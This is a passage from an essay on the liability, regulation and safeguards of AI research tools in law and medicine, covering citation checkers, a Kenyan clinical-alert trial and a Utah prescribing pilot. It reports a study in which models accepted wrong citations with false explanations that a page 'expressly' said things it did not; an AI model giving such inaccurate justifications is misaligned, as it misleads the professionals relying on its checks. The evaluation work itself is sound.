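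A patient would still face courts' long-standing reluctance to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product for liability purposes and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished books from technical tools such as aviation charts, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might, like the charts, count as a product.

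Makers would presumably compare their tools to reference books, as Dahn compares Westlaw's to treatises. The comparison is strongest when a tool repeats a recommendation that a human editor wrote, and much weaker when it combines several studies into new advice about a particular patient, because no author wrote that advice and no editor saw it.

Even if a court allowed the claim, the plaintiff would have to prove that the answer was defective, that the doctor relied on it, and that better advice would have prevented the injury. The maker would reply that it had supplied the sources and expected the doctor to check them. Supplying sources, which helps keep the tool outside FDA's device rules, would also help the maker blame the doctor.

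### What regulation would cost

Makers update these tools every few months. If each new model needed a six-month review before sale, doctors would spend those months using an older and probably less accurate one. FDA can reduce the delay for devices by approving a plan for future changes in advance, but nobody can fully specify how a new language model will behave before testing it. A certificate would also be of little use once users no longer had the version it covered.

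The case for action is still strong because hospitals and law firms cannot verify a maker's error rate from outside, and the professionals expected to catch errors miss many of them. The FDA's independent-review condition gives makers a reason to provide sources but does not require them to publish how often those sources support the answers.

Makers could supply that figure through regular disclosure, at a much lower cost than approval. For each major version, a maker could have outside experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen answers and check the three most important citations in each. At two to five minutes per citation, that would take 100 to 250 hours, plus time to look for omissions. If 3% of answers were flawed, the sample would measure the rate to within about one percentage point. The maker would publish the result with the version, the date and its definition of an error, and could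 release the product during the review. Investors have valued OpenEvidence at $12 billion, so it could easily afford this, though a small start-up might need a smaller sample.

Requiring approval before sale makes more sense when a doctor has no realistic chance to check the tool's output, as with an alert for stroke or sepsis. The FDA already makes this distinction. Ordinary questions in a busy clinic are harder cases, because the doctor could check the source but often won't.

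## Which safeguards have reduced errors?

The best evidence for any safeguard comes from clinics in Kenya, where software reviewed clinicians' decisions and raised alerts. Experts rated the resulting diagnoses and treatment plans more highly, but patients were not clearly healthier. The software was also not a citation-based research tool. Citation checkers catch many of the errors that researchers plant in legal briefs, but a search in December 2026 found no study showing that any safeguard reduced errors in real court filings.

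The table ranks the safeguards by their strongest evidence. "Laboratory test" covers any test outside real work, whether of software or of people.

| Safeguard | Error it targets | Strongest evidence | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alerts about clinicians' decisions | Wrong or missing steps in care | Randomised trial | Ratings of patient records |
| Coaching staff to act on alerts | Good alerts that staff ignore | Field comparison | Ratings of patient records |
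| Automated support checks | Misgrounded citations | Laboratory test | Detection of planted errors |
| Existence checks | Fabricated citations | Laboratory test | Detection of planted errors |
| Accuracy ratings beside AI advice | Uncritical acceptance | Laboratory test | Doctors' scores on written cases |
| Flags for outdated sources | Overruled law, old guidelines | Laboratory test of version tracking only | Accuracy on test questions |
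| Source passage beside the claim | Unsupported claims, omissions | None on errors | Editing time |
| Refusal when sources are thin | Guesses | None that isolates refusal | Unknown |
| Second reader or firm policy | Any | None | Unknown |

A safeguard with a low rank can still be useful. A randomised trial isn't needed to show that a database lookup can expose an invented case, but there is no evidence yet that people use the lookup and act on the result.

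### Checking that a citation exists

An existence checker looks up each citation in a text in a database. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, a free collection of US court opinions, describes its checker in *Citation Lookup API* (2024). The tool accepts about 50 pages at a time, links each valid citation to its opinion and flags those that are invalid or ambiguous. Hicks reports that it now covers more than 18 million citations, up from nearly 10 million at launch. Other checkers continue to appear, including one that Georgia Tech announced in October in *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026).

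Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well AI models check legal citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022, planted errors in half of them, and added 300 AI-written statements of case holdings, most of them wrong. The models could search CourtListener and the web. All but one model found more than 80% of both the invented cases and the citations whose case name and number didn't match.

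False alarms were a bigger problem, because CourtListener is incomplete. The test included 132 genuine citations that the CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 flagged only 25%, partly because it confirmed many of the others elsewhere. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a similar problem with a commercial checker, which caught the citations the reviewer had made up but also rejected valid ones that had only a Westlaw number or an abbreviated case name.

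A lawyer used to dismissing these false alarms might also dismiss a warning about a fake case. In *Whiting*, the lawyers cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty." with a Westlaw number, and LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) reports that no such case exists. A CourtListener lookup would not have found the case, but such a lookup would also miss many genuine decisions cited by Westlaw number.

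Liu and colleagues recommend wider free access to case law and point to Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every decision since 2001. Better access would reduce false alarms. But Canadian courts have still flagged invented cases in more than 100 decisions, mostly in filings by people without lawyers, so free access is not enough if people don't know they need to check.

### What would have caught the *Farris* errors

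The two cases misquoted in *Farris* are real, so checking that they exist would not have caught the misquotations. A case-law lookup would not have covered the sentencing commentary.

Searching each cited document for the quoted words would have exposed all three quotations. Ordinary software with access to the documents can do this almost instantly, but it must allow for the brackets and ellipses lawyers use to adapt quotations.

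The brief claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, but the court had upheld it. A quotation search would still have missed this error. To catch it, a person or a program has to read the decision and compare its outcome with the claim.

### Checking that the source supports the claim

Language models can do some of this reading. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on real citations from court opinions and legal briefs. Verma replaced some with citations to unrelated cases and changed only the page number in others. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole document if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the source supported the claim.

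The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

In one example, an opinion quotes the phrase "statements must be analyzed in context" from a decision about Donald Trump's casino. Verma changed the cited page number to that of a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't on that page. About two thirds of the missed errors Verma examined had a similar false explanation, that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something it didn't. A lawyer who read the explanation without opening the source would have been falsely reassured that the citation was correct.

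Verma then tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a source just because it was on the right topic. The table shows results for four of the models on legal briefs.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Good citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, strict prompt | Good citations flagged, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 11.9% | 89.2% | 19.0% |
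| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.0% | 14.4% | 89.0% | 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% | 5.4% | 77.3% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 79.6% | 50.8% | 89.0% | 59.4% |

Verma concludes that the strict prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, but no better at telling good ones from bad. Most of the results fit that conclusion, but Claude Opus 4.6 did improve. The share of errors it caught rose by 23 percentage points, while the share of good citations it flagged rose by less than 2.

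Suppose a brief has 30 citations of this kind and three are wrong. With the strict prompt, Gemini would flag about eight citations, including 2.7 of the three errors on average. Claude would flag about four, including 2.3 of the errors. Either would save a lot of reading, but a lawyer who opened only the flagged cases would still fairly often file a brief with an error in it. It would be safer to use the flags to decide which cases to read first.

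These rates are approximate. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so some apparent misses were probably citations that happened to remain valid. A wrong page number is also less serious than a misstated holding. AI companies have since released stronger models.

Liu and colleagues tested a wider range of errors. GPT-5 found 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented holdings. It found only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Only 41% of GPT-5's flags were correct, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.8 working through Anthropic's coding agent. However, Claude found only 63% of the errors, while GPT-5 found 84%. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained errors. Most real briefs presumably contain far fewer, so a larger share of the flags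 would be false.

Thorough checking also takes a lot of computing. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or more than four per citation, and reached the 30-step limit on nearly 30% of excerpts. At that rate, the longest brief Liu and colleagues collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would need over 4,000 steps.

Citation checkers have had a few successes on real filings. Liu and colleagues' system found more than 10 human citation mistakes in the original briefs. Charlotin reports that his own checker, PelAIkan, found at least two invented citations in a Kansas filing whose accuracy the court had not determined. But both checks came too late to prevent the errors, because the filings were already before the courts. A search in December 2026 found no miss or false-alarm rates for a support checker in a clinical tool.

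### Flagging overruled law and old guidelines

A check that a cited case supports the brief's claim can still pass a case that is no longer good law. Lawyers catch this with a citator such as Shepard's or KeyCite, both of which require a paid subscription. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples of good and bad law from more than 80 volunteer experts, according to Hicks. Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepards and KeyCite* (2026) describes another new AI citator, from Filevine, whose main business is not legal research.

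There is little evidence on how much these flags reduce errors in AI answers. The closest evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which tracking document versions made retrieval much more accurate. That result supports recording which version replaced which, but it doesn't show how well any particular citator works. Evidence on clinical tools is similarly limited. Public databases flag most retracted papers, but there seems to be no comparable test of flags on superseded guidelines.

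How a tool responds to a warning that a case has been overruled also matters. If Magesh and colleagues are right, Westlaw's 2024 tool removed the citation but left the claim in the answer. It would be safer to remove or rewrite the claim, or to display the warning beside it.

### Declining to answer

A tool that refuses to answer when its search finds little should guess less often, but it will sometimes refuse questions it would have answered correctly.

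Refusals make the remaining answers more reliable only if the tool tends to refuse questions it would have got wrong. Suppose a tool would get 20 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it refuses 30. If it refuses at random, about 14 of its 70 answers will be wrong, which is still 20%. If the 30 include 15 of the 20 it would have got wrong, only five of its 70 answers will be wrong, or about 7%.

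Ask Practical Law AI seems closer to the first case, because Magesh and colleagues found that most of its answers were incomplete and nearly half of the rest contained hallucinations. To measure the benefit of refusing, researchers would have to make a tool answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got wrong.

A tool should also point out when a question contains a false premise. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates when a legal expert's questions contained one. Refusing to answer only when sources are scarce would not help, because a search on such a question may well return plenty of text.

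### Putting the source beside the claim

Showing the relevant passage next to each claim makes checking quicker. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. A language model first extracts the key facts from the transcript, with page and line numbers. It then compares those facts with an AI-written summary, marks unsupported statements, and lists facts the summary left out. Clicking on a fact opens the testimony it came from.

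In one example, a summary says that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony mentions the amount but not life insurance, a gap that a hurried reader could easily miss. The prototype therefore marks the citation as insufficient.

The list of missing facts is the most valuable feature, because links to sources can't reveal an omission. But a language model compiles the list, so the list can also omit facts. Farzi and colleagues report no test with users. They cite a 2021 study in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and shortened their editing time. Neither result shows that the experts made fewer errors, and more trust could do harm if the summary is wrong. Lewis works for Nextpoint, which supported the project.

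In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, doctors often accepted wrong answers when shown highlighted passages, which gives some reason for caution. There is better evidence for displaying an estimate of the advice's accuracy, which helped trained physicians cope with planted errors in the experiment described earlier. But that experiment used written cases, and a real tool would have to rate its own answers reliably.

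### A second reader or a firm policy

A colleague who reads the cited cases can catch any kind of error, including some that citation checkers don't look for. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice these errors.

The Sixth Circuit suggested firm-wide AI policies in *Farris*. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit went further and required human review of every filing that uses AI (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). A search in December 2026 found no study measuring whether a second reader or a firm policy reduces errors. A policy alone isn't enough, since the Delaware lawyer who filed false quotations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

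If each reader independently caught 80% of the errors, a second reader would cut the share missed from 20% to 4%. The real gain is probably smaller, because a citation plausible enough to fool one lawyer may fool another. The second reader might do better by reading the case and writing down its holding before looking at the brief. Under the earlier assumptions about time and fees, a second full check would cost another $900.

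Some judges have ordered checks that are harder to fake. Charlotin's database lists a Georgia lawyer who must attach to every filing a sworn statement that he or she has personally checked all the citations and quotations. A federal court in Montana ordered a man without a lawyer to file a paper copy of every authority he cites. Copies help only if they come from a reliable source. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted opinions that ChatGPT had written. In *Farris*, the court required copies from Westlaw or LexisNexis.

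Opposing lawyers can also catch fabricated citations. Verma describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California appeal in which the court refused to award the opposing side money for such citations, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported them. The ruling gives opposing lawyers a reason to check citations, but they can do so only after the brief has reached the court.

### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

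Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mostly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its software, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' decisions for mistakes after they make them. Unlike a research tool, it doesn't answer questions or cite documents.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI tool that reviews the patient's record so far whenever a clinician finishes a part of it, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice the clinician can ignore. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still decides what to do. An earlier version ran only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

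In early 2025 Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the alerts. For the rest, the software recorded the alerts without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group the clinician was in. The table shows how much less often clinicians with alerts made each kind of error.

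| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks, with active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reported figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29% in the later period, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%. In the first month, the reductions in both were small enough to be due to chance.

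The active rollout consisted of coaching by colleagues, recognition for clinicians who used the tool well, and reports showing each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Penda also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

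OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Another weakness is that the physicians who gave the ratings saw only the written records, and an alert about a missing detail can improve the record without changing the patient's care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used a better design in Nigeria. Physicians treated the same patients themselves and judged the care plans against what they had seen, with laboratory tests as a further check.

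*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool's effect on patient outcomes at 16 Penda clinics, from April to July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult, and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

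The records again looked better. The odds that experts approved of the diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. Prescribing of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly improve.

Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the trial offered no extra incentives to use it. Greater use of the advice might have produced a larger effect, but this has not been shown.

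Michigan Public (2026) reports on a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are too rare for a trial of this size to measure. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would require more than 100,000 patients.

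The model cost four US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. The four cents excludes building the software and coaching the staff, which may be the larger expense.

The most useful lesson from AI Consult for research tools is that a check should run automatically while the user can still change the decision. A similar idea is becoming more accepted in law. A speaker at Filevine's briefing told Legaltech Monitor that citation checking is now a necessary step in producing any document that relies on case law. A drafting program could check each citation as the lawyer adds it and interrupt only for serious problems. Law firms could test this as Penda did, by recording the warnings for every lawyer but showing them to only half.

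### Loosening review in stages

Utah is testing physician review of an AI that prescribes. "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health can prescribe from a short list of topical acne treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI isn't a research tool, and the pilot's results are pending.

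This design would reduce the work of review over time, but the early stages could detect only fairly common errors. As with the contract summaries discussed earlier, 100 cases without a serious mistake would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3%. After 500 such cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for mild skin creams, but riskier drugs would need many more cases before physicians relaxed their review.
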